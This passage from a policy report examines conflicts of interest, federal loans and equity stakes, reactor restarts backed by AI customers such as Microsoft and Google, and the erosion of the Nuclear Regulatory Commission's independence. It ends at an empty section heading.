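A separate ethics regulation covers recent ties. For one year after leaving a board, an official should stay out of matters involving the company if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. That year ended for Wright in February 2026. After that, no federal rule treats the old board seat as a conflict, although friendships and a belief in the company's technology can last longer. A fair argument for the cut-off is that a government that refused to appoint anyone who had ever worked in the nuclear industry would have trouble finding people who understand reactors.

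An official's adult children and siblings can also own any amount of a reactor company without triggering Section 208, though the securities rule for company executives covers the same relatives. Section 208, a criminal law, also requires knowledge, so it doesn't apply to an official who has money in a venture fund but doesn't know what the fund owns.

Section 208 does not apply to people who influence the government if they hold no office in it. According to ProPublica's sources, Peter Thiel, whose Founders Fund has invested in a nuclear fuel start-up and a reactor company, questioned a candidate for a senior DOE nuclear job about deregulation. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist with nuclear investments, helped pick staff for the new administration. Leaders of nuclear start-ups also commented on draft executive orders before President Trump signed them.

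The president is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to cabinet secretaries. Trump is the largest shareholder in Trump Media, which owns Truth Social, through a trust that Donald Trump Jr. controls. In December 2025 Trump Media announced a merger with TAE Technologies, a fusion company that counts Google among its investors. Under the announced terms, each company's shareholders would own about half of the new company, which would have given Trump roughly a fifth. The president appoints the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the heads of the departments that fund fusion research. A cabinet secretary with the same holding would have to sell it, stay out of decisions about fusion companies or obtain a waiver.

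One funding decision since then shows no sign of favouritism towards TAE. In October 2026 the Commerce Department announced $389 million in research awards for four companies, listed in CFi.CN's *美国39亿美元力推功率半导体 AI数据中心与核聚变获支持* (2026). The four include two of TAE's competitors, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, but not TAE. This is only one round of awards, and TAE may not have applied.

### The government as lender and part-owner

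The government has a growing financial interest in these companies. The DOE has made loans, such as the one for the Three Mile Island restart, and a lender wants the plant to earn enough to repay the debt but gains nothing extra if the company does very well. The government has also begun to ask for shares, which would let it gain from a company's success. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the research awards, said in July 2026 that the department would take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company it was funding in an earlier round. The October awards have the same condition.

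Helion's award of up to $175 million is for semiconductors that can handle the electrical pulses in its fusion machine. EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026) described the award as not yet final. If it goes through, the government will own shares in Helion alongside Altman and, according to Stenlund's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026), investors with links to Trump. Federal officials who later decide on grants for Helion, or on OpenAI's purchases from it, would be raising or lowering the value of the government's own shares.

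A much larger deal involves Westinghouse, which designed the reactors at the Vogtle plant. Its owners, Brookfield and Cameco, announced in October 2025 that the government would arrange financing and permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. In return, the government is to receive 20 percent of any cash Westinghouse pays out beyond the first $17.5 billion, once the government has committed to the projects. It can also require a stock-market listing by January 2029 if Westinghouse would be worth at least $30 billion. The government's share of the payouts would then become a right to buy shares, up to 20 percent of the company's value above $17.5 billion.

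The NRC has to license those reactors. Each approval, and each month cut from a review, would bring the government closer to its payout. Section 208 does not cover this conflict, because a commissioner who helps the Treasury earns nothing personally. In the National Academies' terms, it is closer to a conflict of obligation, between promoting an industry and regulating it. Congress separated those two jobs when it created the NRC.

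A regulator can still do its job when the government owns the company it oversees. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs several reactors, and the NRC has licensed, inspected and fined it for decades. The Westinghouse deal is riskier mainly because the government benefits from new orders, and that benefit depends on approvals the NRC has yet to give.

### Whether an investor's stake could weaken safety culture

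*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, warns that AI developers are investing in the nuclear companies that are meant to power their data centres. It says the resulting conflicts of interest may compromise the "organizational capabilities and safety culture" of the licensee, the company that holds the NRC's licence and answers for safety. Safety culture is the set of habits that make people at a plant put safety ahead of output, such as reporting a bad weld when the schedule is already late.

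The report states this concern in one sentence and gives no case where it has happened, so the mechanism described here is an inference. A board sets budgets, appoints the chief executive and decides what bonuses reward. If two directors come from a company whose data centres are waiting for power, they may press for bonuses tied to the plant's start date, and employees will notice what their managers are paid for. This could affect safety even if no director mentions it.

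Defenders of these investments have good arguments. Big customers commonly hold minority stakes in their suppliers in many industries. The stakes in X-energy are also public, since the contents page of its 2026 prospectus lists sections on principal stockholders and related-party transactions. An accident would destroy the value of Amazon's X-energy shares and probably its plans for 5 GW of the same reactor. A rich investor can also keep a start-up from running short of cash, which tempts companies to skip tests.

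Self-interest gives an investor a reason to avoid accidents, but not one strong enough to replace an inspector, because accidents are unlikely and delays are common. Suppose an accident would wipe out an investor's $1 billion stake, and a shortcut adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, which equals the NRC's entire benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core. The investor's expected loss is $100,000 a year, or $6 million over sixty years. On the assumptions used earlier for idle chips, equipment waiting for 320 MW loses about $5 million in value every day. If the accident would cost the investor $50 billion in all, counting lost power and reputation, the expected loss over sixty years rises to $300 million, which equals about two months of delay.

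The more effective reply is that Amazon owns no share of the licensee. X-energy licenses its design and sells fuel "without owning or operating plants", according to Quartr's *X-Energy (XE) Registration filing summary* (2026). Energy Northwest, a public power agency that already runs a reactor nearby, would operate Cascade. Amazon's directors can influence how X-energy designs the reactor and how quickly it finishes its safety analysis, but have no vote on whether Energy Northwest shuts the plant down.

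That reply does not work everywhere. X-energy, which has Amazon's directors on its board, needs a separate NRC licence for its fuel factory and is responsible for safety there. Oklo intends to design, own and operate its reactors, so an investor or a customer who has paid in advance would deal directly with the people who decide when to shut a reactor down. X-energy could easily reduce the risk by keeping Amazon's directors out of votes on Amazon's power contracts and on bonuses tied to construction dates.

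## Restarting closed reactors for AI customers

X-energy has not yet built any of the reactors Amazon has ordered. An AI developer that wants nuclear power sooner can back a restart, in which an owner reopens a reactor it had certified as permanently closed. Three American owners are attempting restarts: Constellation at Crane in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1), NextEra Energy at Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Holtec at Palisades in Michigan. According to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it.

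Microsoft has a contract for Crane and Google has one for Duane Arnold. Palisades has no AI customer, which makes it a useful comparison.

### How a closed reactor gets permission to run

An owner that closes a reactor for good certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has stopped operating the reactor and removed the fuel. It keeps its licence but may no longer run the reactor or put fuel in it. No regulation describes how to reverse this. Dennis Moore, Constellation's licensing lead for the restart, notes in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* that the NRC acknowledged the gap in 2021, when it turned down a petition for a new rule, and added that no law forbids a restart. Owners therefore ask the NRC for an exemption.

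1. The owner applies for an exemption from the rule that makes the two certifications final.
2. It applies to amend its licence. The amendments bring back the technical specifications (the limits within which operators must keep the reactor), the full emergency plan and the full security plan, all of which the owner scaled back after closure.
3. The NRC assesses the environmental effects. If it finds no significant impact, it does not have to write a longer impact statement.
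4. The owner repairs and tests equipment, retrains operators, and restores its control-room simulator and its fire-protection and maintenance programmes. NRC inspectors check the work as it goes on.
5. The owner and local authorities rehearse an accident while the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grade them.
6. If the NRC is satisfied, it approves the exemption and the amendments. The owner can then withdraw its certifications and load fuel.
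7. Operators heat the plant up, start the chain reaction, connect to the grid and raise the power in stages.

A plant that receives an exemption must still meet its old operating requirements again before it runs. The bigger concern is that the NRC has no fixed standard for restarts that it could cite if someone pressed it to hurry. AI customers did not shape the procedure, though. Holtec asked for the Palisades exemption in September 2023, a year before Microsoft signed for Crane. An NRC scientist quoted by PNNL (2026), the national laboratory that helped with the Palisades environmental review, said the work "established a baseline" for reviewing other restarts.

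The procedure gives opponents little opportunity to intervene. The NRC offered a single chance to request a hearing on Constellation's exemption and amendments together, with a deadline of 27 April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026). That was ten months before the emergency exercise. The NRC can accept late petitions based on new information, but they must meet a higher standard. It also determined that the amendments involve "no significant hazards consideration", which lets it issue them before any hearing is over.

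### Crane and Microsoft

Crane was in good condition when it closed in September 2019. It had run at over 99 percent of capacity in its last year, and its steam generators were only ten years old. Constellation inspected them in 2024, with NRC staff observing, and found nothing abnormal. Workers had drained most of the plant's systems but removed no major component.

Constellation announced the restart and Microsoft's twenty-year contract in September 2024. The project costs $1.6 billion, and the Department of Energy is lending $1 billion of it.

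Crane's licence expires in April 2034, so if the plant starts in mid-2027, the licence will cover about seven of the twenty years in Microsoft's contract. Constellation does not plan to apply for an extension until early 2029, according to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*. Microsoft and Constellation are relying on an approval that the NRC has not yet considered, but Constellation could probably recover its investment even if the NRC refused. Recovering $1.6 billion over seven years with an 8 percent return takes about $307 million a year, and the plant would make a profit of $398 million a year at the illustrative $100 price used earlier in this report. A restart that needed all twenty years to pay for itself would depend much more on the NRC's decision.

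That calculation assumes that Crane can sell everything it produces. PJM, the regional grid operator, agreed to reconnect the plant from 2027 but warned that the transmission upgrades needed to carry all of its power might not be ready until after 2030. At the same illustrative price, every 100 MW the grid could not carry would cost Constellation about $79 million a year.

Constellation's way around the problem was to transfer grid rights from Eddystone, a plant it owns near Philadelphia. Two 380 MW units there were due to close in 2025, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright kept them open with a series of emergency orders, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The units held capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant earn money in PJM's capacity market by promising to be available when the grid needs it. Constellation argued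 that Eddystone could obey the orders without those rights. On 1 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) granted a waiver that lets the company move 760 MW of them to Crane. FERC found that the transfer could allow Crane to run fully before the end of 2030 and would not harm third parties.

Wright's Department of Energy (DOE) had a stake in the outcome because it was Crane's lender. But FERC decides independently of the DOE, and it had rejected Amazon's plan for Susquehanna. The benefit to Constellation is not in itself evidence of favouritism.

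The DOE was more directly involved in the environmental review, where its loan office helped assess a project it had already financed. In September 2026 the NRC concluded that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported. The NRC led the review, and the loan office issued the finding with it. Agencies often share such reviews to avoid duplicating work, and NRC staff had published the same conclusion in draft in June for public comment.

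That finding did not give Constellation permission to restart. In late September the exemption and the three amendments were still pending, and the emergency plan cannot get final approval before the graded exercise in February 2027. Federal officials said at a public meeting in July that the plant was on track to produce power by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

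On that schedule, Constellation has only four or five months after the exercise to obtain the approvals, load the fuel and test the plant. At Palisades, Holtec began loading fuel thirteen months after the NRC reauthorised operation, and the reactor was still not running three months later. Crane should need less time because the plant is in better condition and Constellation is doing much of the repair work before approval. Constellation says the restart is ahead of schedule. But a poor result in the exercise or an inspection would immediately threaten the date, so any pressure from the Microsoft contract is most likely to show in the spring of 2027.

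### Duane Arnold and Google

Duane Arnold is at an earlier stage. Its owner had planned to close it in October 2020, because replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind, was projected to save Iowa customers $300 million. A derecho, a violent windstorm, damaged the plant that August, and it never reopened. Dalrymple reported in the magazine *New Energy World* that Google has since agreed to buy its power for 25 years. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, has said that company officials "felt really good about the ability to bring it back".

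The DOE is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three restarts. Subtracting the loans for the other two leaves up to about $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold, the smallest of the three.

| | Crane | Duane Arnold | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 835 MW | About 610 MW | 805 MW |
| Closed | September 2019 | August 2020 | May 2022 |
| Buyer | Microsoft, 20 years | Google, 25 years | Electricity cooperatives in the Midwest |
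| Federal lender | DOE, $1 billion | DOE, up to about $1.9 billion | DOE, up to $1.52 billion |
| Owner's target | Mid-2027 | Early 2029, as announced in 2025 | Early 2027, after missing late 2025 and early 2026 |

These dates are the owners' targets. The companies have not published the more important date, if there is one, after which the buyer can cancel.

### Palisades, the plant without an AI customer

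Holtec took over Palisades in June 2022 to dismantle it. *Palisades Stealth Timeline* (Kamps, 2026), a chronology by an opponent of the restart, dates Holtec's first request to the DOE for restart money to 5 July, a week after it took ownership. Holtec and Michigan's governor announced the plan that September, before ChatGPT was released. State officials, who wanted to keep the jobs and the electricity, also provided money.

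The most serious repair was to the steam generators. In each one, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. A cracked tube can let radioactive water leak into the clean water. After inspections in 2024, Holtec asked the NRC in February 2025 for permission to repair tubes by sleeving, which means fixing a narrower tube inside the damaged stretch. The NRC sent two sets of questions, audited the work and approved the method on 30 October 2025, according to its *Palisades Nuclear Plant*. It had restored the plant's authority to operate three months earlier, before the reactor was ready.

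Welds caused further delay. Sierra Club's *Issues continue to pile up for Palisades Nuclear Plant restart* (2026), written by opponents of the restart, reported that original weld records were missing, that Holtec wanted to substitute modern engineering analysis for them, and that Holtec had admitted to unauthorised welds on tubes that hold the control rods. The NRC had expected to settle four of Holtec's requests about welds and reactor fittings by 10 November 2025. It took between three weeks and five months longer, partly because Holtec had to supply more information. The NRC would probably have moved faster if it had put Holtec's timetable first.

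The NRC was more accommodating about working hours. Its fatigue rules allow looser limits during the first sixty days of an outage. Holtec used up those sixty days in October 2025 and then obtained three more sixty-day periods, with breaks of five days to four weeks. In June 2026 the NRC granted a fourth exemption that lasted until nine days before fuel loading. It covered operators, radiation-protection staff, the fire brigade and maintenance workers. NRC staff acknowledged in the notice, *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2026), that repeated exemptions are "not common practice" and that fatigue accumulates.

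The NRC staff's reasoning had also changed. For the first three exemptions, they had treated Palisades like an operating plant in an outage and had asked Holtec for stronger precautions each time. For the fourth, they did a new risk assessment and gave weight to the reactor being empty and its spent fuel having cooled for four years. Those are sound reasons to worry less about an accident that harms the public. But tired workers could still make mistakes on equipment that will later have to protect a running reactor, although testing should catch many of them.

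These exemptions are the clearest evidence of schedule pressure at any of the three plants. Holtec said it needed them to complete the restart work.

Michigan Public later reported two violations of radiation-protection rules at Palisades (Dwyer, 2026). Some workers had received higher doses than expected, though a plant spokesman said none came near the federal limit. The NRC rated the violations as having very low safety significance and imposed no penalty.

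Holtec began loading fuel at the end of August. On 21 September it announced that it had stopped because one fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) had tilted after the loading machine released it. Ordinary refuelling equipment could not lift the assembly, so Holtec had a special machine built in two weeks, and the NRC issued a one-time emergency change to the plant's licensing basis so staff could use it. World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026) reported in late October that staff had moved the assembly to the spent fuel pool.

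While the loading was on hold, the NRC reported on interviews its inspectors had held between July and September, asking staff whether they felt able to raise safety concerns. Most did, and the inspectors found no violations. But in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, they found a "chilled work environment", in which employees hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation. Managers had the information to notice this, and their response had not worked. The letter in the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-Up Inspection Report* (2026) asked Holtec to commission an independent evaluation. The NRC was still confident in the restart because other people also check the work and staff throughout the plant follow procedures.

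I find that last part less convincing than the rest of the letter. Quality assurance is one of the main checks on parts and paperwork, and Palisades had already lost time over missing weld records. The NRC can fairly reply that it found the problem itself, published it, and named the departments involved.

By 30 November Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies at Palisades and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). It still had to test the control and safety systems before starting the chain reaction.

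### Whether the trouble follows the customer or the loan

Palisades has so far had more delays, exemptions and safety disputes than Crane or Duane Arnold, although they have AI customers and it does not. This suggests that AI customers are not the main source of pressure. Reported worries about Crane have mostly concerned evacuation plans and memories of the 1979 accident, which destroyed the neighbouring reactor.

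The federal loans do not explain the difference either, since the DOE is lending to all three owners. The loans may add to the pressure on each of them, but Constellation has not had the difficulties at Crane that Holtec has had.

The owner and the plant's condition explain the record better. Canary Media's *A retired nuclear plant in Michigan is about to restart* points out that Holtec had never built, run or restarted a reactor, whereas Constellation already runs a large fleet. Palisades also needed steam-generator repairs that Crane did not. According to an article by a critic on the website of TMIA, a campaign group concerned with Three Mile Island, Holtec may have another reason to hurry because it wants to raise up to $10 billion by selling shares to the public, which would be easier with a working reactor.

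Three plants that differ in owner, age, condition and customer cannot settle the question. Crane has not reached the stage at which Palisades' fuel tilted, and Duane Arnold is further behind. Technology companies could also choose which reactors to back, and one with ten-year-old steam generators and an experienced operator is an obvious choice. Crane may therefore have avoided trouble so far because Microsoft chose well, not because its contract is harmless.

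Palisades is not a perfect comparison either. No single AI company is waiting for its power, but AI has helped it indirectly. Breakthrough Energy's *New horizons for nuclear power on the banks of Lake Michigan* describes how electricity demand from data centres changed the calculation for companies like Holtec, and how President Trump gave restarts priority for federal loans.

If Constellation runs late at Crane, a better test will be whether it requests repeated exemptions from the working-hour limits or permission to postpone repairs until after the restart. Holtec's record shows that an owner may make such requests without any AI customer, so one request would prove little. Several requests just before a date in Microsoft's contract would be stronger evidence, but outsiders would need to know the date.

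### Whether the money is going to safety

Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the taxpayers' money in these projects should go towards reducing safety risks. Engineers designed most American reactors for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. A windstorm closed the Duane Arnold plant two months before its planned closure. Lyman told the Associated Press that owners could restore closed plants if they set the right level of safety and paid for it, but said, "That's not happening at this point."

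Under the NRC's published requirements, the owner of a closed reactor must return its equipment to a safe state and make any upgrades needed to meet the plant's operating requirements. These are largely the requirements in force when the plant closed, plus rules that apply to every running reactor. One such rule, adopted after the Fukushima accident in Japan, requires portable pumps and generators for extreme events, and it applies to Crane. The NRC treats a restarted reactor like one that never closed and does not ask for everything it would want in a new plant.

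The dispute is mainly over which standard to apply. The NRC's position is consistent, because it would be odd to demand more of Crane than of a similar reactor down the river that has kept running. Lyman's objection is stronger against the DOE. The NRC has to justify each new demand on an owner, but the DOE was free to decide what its loans should pay for and could have made extra protection against storms or floods a condition.

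Palisades also has unfinished safety work from before it closed. In 2004 the NRC asked owners of reactors like Palisades to show that debris from a pipe break would not block the water supply for emergency cooling. In December 2024 Holtec was still giving the agency a schedule for the remaining work. The NRC has kept asking, but it has tolerated the delay for two decades, and for most of that time nobody needed power for AI.

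Engineers outside the companies disagree about how hard a restart is. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compared it to getting a car back on the road after a few idle years. He said there is a lot to track, but the task is relatively straightforward. In *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis* (2026), Arnie Gundersen warns of a serious release of radiation at Palisades. Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, is an expert witness for the restart's opponents, and he says the NRC has ignored or rebuffed his concerns for three years. Allen was talking about restarts in general and Gundersen about one plant with a first-time operator and missing weld records, so both could be right.

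## Whether AI demand has weakened the nuclear regulator's independence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that workers in two departments at Palisades feared reporting problems. It published the finding and remained confident in the restart. The reliability of that judgment depends on whether the agency was free to reach the opposite one. Since early 2025 the White House has taken control of many decisions the NRC used to make itself, and President Trump has cited AI's need for electricity as one reason. This doesn't show that AI companies caused the change.

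### What made the NRC independent

Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s critics attacked its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power eventually agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission, give safety regulation to the new NRC, and give promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE).

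Congress limited the president's control over the NRC. It gave the agency five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not for voting against a reactor. As an independent commission, the NRC also wrote its own rules without the White House review that applied to draft rules from ordinary departments.

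None of this made the NRC impartial. Critics have often accused it of being too accommodating to the industry, and the companies it regulates pay most of its budget through fees. But a president who wanted a reactor approved had to persuade the commissioners rather than order them to approve it. In Japan, where the regulator and the industry were closer, investigators listed their cosy ties as a chief cause of the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to ProPublica.

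### What the White House has changed

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews other departments' rules. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the public now sees a draft from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only after the NRC and that office have agreed on it, and that the president decides if they cannot agree. One person familiar with the arrangement told Camacho that the aim was "no daylight between the White House and the NRC".

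The order that deals with the NRC itself came on 23 May 2025 and appears in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It sets a limit of eighteen months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also calls for fixed deadlines on uprates, licence amendments and licence transfers. Several AI contracts depend on these approvals, including Meta's with Vistra and Google's with Constellation.

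The NRC bills applicants by the hour, and the order enforces each deadline by capping those fees. The clock may stop only when the applicant is at fault. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency bears the cost of any further questions. Trump complained that hourly billing had rewarded slow reviews, which is plausible, but the cap penalises thorough ones.

Trump also ordered that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". That moves the agency partway back towards the dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress ended in 1974. The order shrinks the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who review the staff's work, to the minimum the law allows. In July 2026, Democrats objected to a bill that would limit such independent reviews (Patteson 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent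 reviews of nuclear reactors*).

The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final versions by 23 November 2026. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter to the NRC's chairman in which two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the revision, including the rules on radiation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported that the main overhaul of licensing and oversight was still a proposal at that point.

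Trump also fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in an email the White House sent on 13 June 2025. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica links the dismissal to Hanson's remarks about the agency's independence, while Camacho links it to Hanson's criticism of cuts to the federal workforce. The president's team explained that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

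Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for looser standards, left that summer. Three people told Camacho that at an earlier White House meeting, a senior aide made clear to Caputo that the energy secretary was in charge. Caputo's resignation email cited family reasons, and she has not commented on the meeting. If the account is right, even a commissioner who agreed with the policy objected to how the White House imposed it. In September the two remaining Democrats told senators that Trump might fire them at any time. In January 2026 Trump replaced the chairman with Ho Nieh.

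The law that should have protected Hanson has probably lost its force. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without showing cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions. The court decided only the trade commission's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of agencies are now "on precarious legal footing". The NRC writes binding rules and judges licence disputes, and the majority treated both as executive powers that the president must control. The president can therefore very likely dismiss its commissioners without cause. The same is probably true of the Federal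 Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which rejected Amazon's plan for Susquehanna.

The ruling could hurt AI developers as well. The commission's independence protected both the public from presidents eager to expand nuclear power and the industry from presidents hostile to it. A twenty-year power contract will outlast several administrations, and a future president who dislikes nuclear power could fire commissioners for approving too much. Congress could still make that harder, for example by requiring a supermajority for the commission's votes, which would give the minority party a say.

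A steering committee below the commissioners now oversees the rewrite of the rules. Its members include Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer who entered government through Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), David Taggart, the NRC's top lawyer, who came from the DOE, and Mike King, a career NRC official. The committee gives staff feedback and proposes changes, and the commissioners keep the final vote. Two DOE officials told Camacho that the DOGE official stationed at the agency has not told commissioners how to vote on any item. However, according to records that ProPublica reviewed, Cohen told DOE colleagues in 2025 to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

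Between January 2025 and mid-February 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined. The agency had hired nearly 350 in the last year of the Biden administration. The losses were heaviest among veterans and in the teams that handle the safety of reactors and nuclear materials. Some of the losses may reverse, since the order allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. But a smaller staff has to meet shorter deadlines while rewriting the rules. At one recent licensing hearing, the NRC's lawyers withdrew, citing "limited resources", which the judge said was the first time in more than twenty years.

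Several NRC officials told reporters that colleagues are now afraid to disagree. One said that people "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment" when it finds the same problem at a power plant, as it did at Palisades.

There is less evidence that any particular licensing decision has changed. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the DOE or the White House, but they spoke anonymously and did not name a reactor that the staff had wanted to refuse. The NRC's conduct at Palisades suggests that it has kept some independence. Well after Hanson's dismissal, it still missed Holtec's preferred dates because of issues with welds and criticised the plant's managers in public. Murray and Kaptur asked for better evidence, including every formal dissent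 that NRC staff have filed against the new rules and management's answer to each.

### Reactors that need no NRC licence

Some companies can now start a reactor without applying to the NRC. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the DOE and the military can authorise non-commercial ones, such as demonstration projects (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). In June 2025 the DOE opened its authorisation process to private companies through the Reactor Pilot Program. Under the program's terms, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), these reactors "will not require Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing" and the NRC will fast-track the designs later.

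The programme has moved quickly. Its goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had predicted that only one or two might make it, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance noted. The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first on 4 June, the second on 18 June and the third on 6 July. In August, Oklo's test reactor in Texas became the fifth, and the first on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*). The DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation in November (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US test reactor cleared for operations*). Reaching criticality is an achievement, but a reactor can do it at almost no power, so it is little evidence of whether the design can shed its heat safely after years at full output.

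AI sites have a separate route to reactor approval. A second order from 23 May 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the energy secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors on Department of Energy (DOE) land, and lists "powering AI infrastructure" first among its purposes. It also reserves at least twenty metric tons of enriched uranium for private projects of this kind that the DOE regulates. The DOE's Idaho site has identified about 44,000 acres for AI projects and will favour bidders who supply their own power, which may include advanced reactors, according to the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers*.

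Under present policy, an AI data centre could run on a reactor that the NRC never licensed, though the legal limits are uncertain. The 1974 Act gives the NRC authority over demonstration reactors that feed a utility's system or that exist to show a design is fit for commercial use. A private reactor that sells power to a private data centre on federal land is close to these categories, and labelling it "national security" may not settle whether the NRC has authority over it.

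For most companies the DOE route is a head start on a commercial licence. Oklo, for instance, is taking its first power plant in Idaho through the DOE while also seeking NRC licensing for later commercial operation (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). It therefore matters how closely the NRC re-examines a design that the DOE has already passed. Trump's order tells the NRC to look only at risks from the new use, not at those the DOE or the military has addressed. In April the NRC proposed a rule to that effect (Federal Register, 2026). On 22 October it finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from DOE and military demonstrations (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026).

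It makes sense for the NRC to use another agency's data, since nobody gains from repeating a good experiment. Relying on the DOE's conclusions is more questionable, because the DOE's job is to promote these reactors. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in 2025 that Cohen had talked about the NRC giving such designs a sort of "rubber-stamp", and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misdescribed it, and that Cohen wanted NRC staff to join the DOE's review so the agencies could work in parallel. Guidance from January 2026 fits the second account, letting NRC staff observe and ask questions during a DOE review. Steve Burns, an NRC chairman under President Obama, called the guidance a "good thing" but told Camacho that the real test will be what the NRC does with the first designs to arrive this way.

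### The case for the changes

Reformers point out that the old system produced very few reactors. According to Trump's order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that owners later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order also argues, more convincingly than its tone suggests, that a regulator that counts only the risks of nuclear power will ignore the harm from the coal and gas people burn instead, including deaths from pollution.

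The existing rules also fit new designs badly. They are based on very large plants, so they can require fences of a certain height around a reactor that its owner plans to bury, or a set number of operators for each unit in a cluster of small ones. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, told ProPublica that a practical way to build and test new designs had been "a missing link in the innovation cycle" in the United States. The DOE's pilot programme now provides a way to do this.

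Nieh, the current chairman, answered the charge about independence at a conference in June 2026. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said, adding that the agency would not cut itself off from the country's needs. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he said the NRC agreed with the administration about speed and was not compromising safety, and that he gave soaring demand for power as the reason to hurry. A regulator can work faster without lowering its standards, but Nieh's answer does not address what happens when a commissioner thinks a review needs more time and the president, who can now dismiss that commissioner, disagrees.

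The most useful source is probably the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants more reactors and supports many of the new rules. Its chief executive, Judi Greenwald, told Camacho that the administration arrived thinking the NRC was the problem and had not realised that the agency was already getting faster. White House review has slowed some rules. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule for fusion plants in May 2025, and it was still under review the following February. Greenwald wants the White House to restore more of the agency's independence, partly because public support for nuclear power depends on it.

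Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that regulation caused the lack of new reactors, which he blames on cheap gas and scarce finance. He describes the regulatory changes as an experiment on the theory that regulation was the obstacle. The Vogtle reactors partly support his view, since they had their licences and still finished seven years late. But long reviews also raise financing costs, so the two explanations overlap.

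Britain has tried to speed up its nuclear regulation through a slower and more open process than the United States. The government set up a taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the competition authority, which published an interim report in August 2025 and a final one that November. Fingleton was as critical of excessive caution as Trump was, and made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead Britain's overlapping regulators. But the public could read and respond to the interim proposals before ministers acted on any of them, and the plan did not involve firing regulators. The American changes may still affect Britain, because a September 2025 agreement lets each country's regulator draw on the other's safety assessments, which makes British reviews somewhat dependent on the NRC's judgement.

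### Whether AI companies caused the changes

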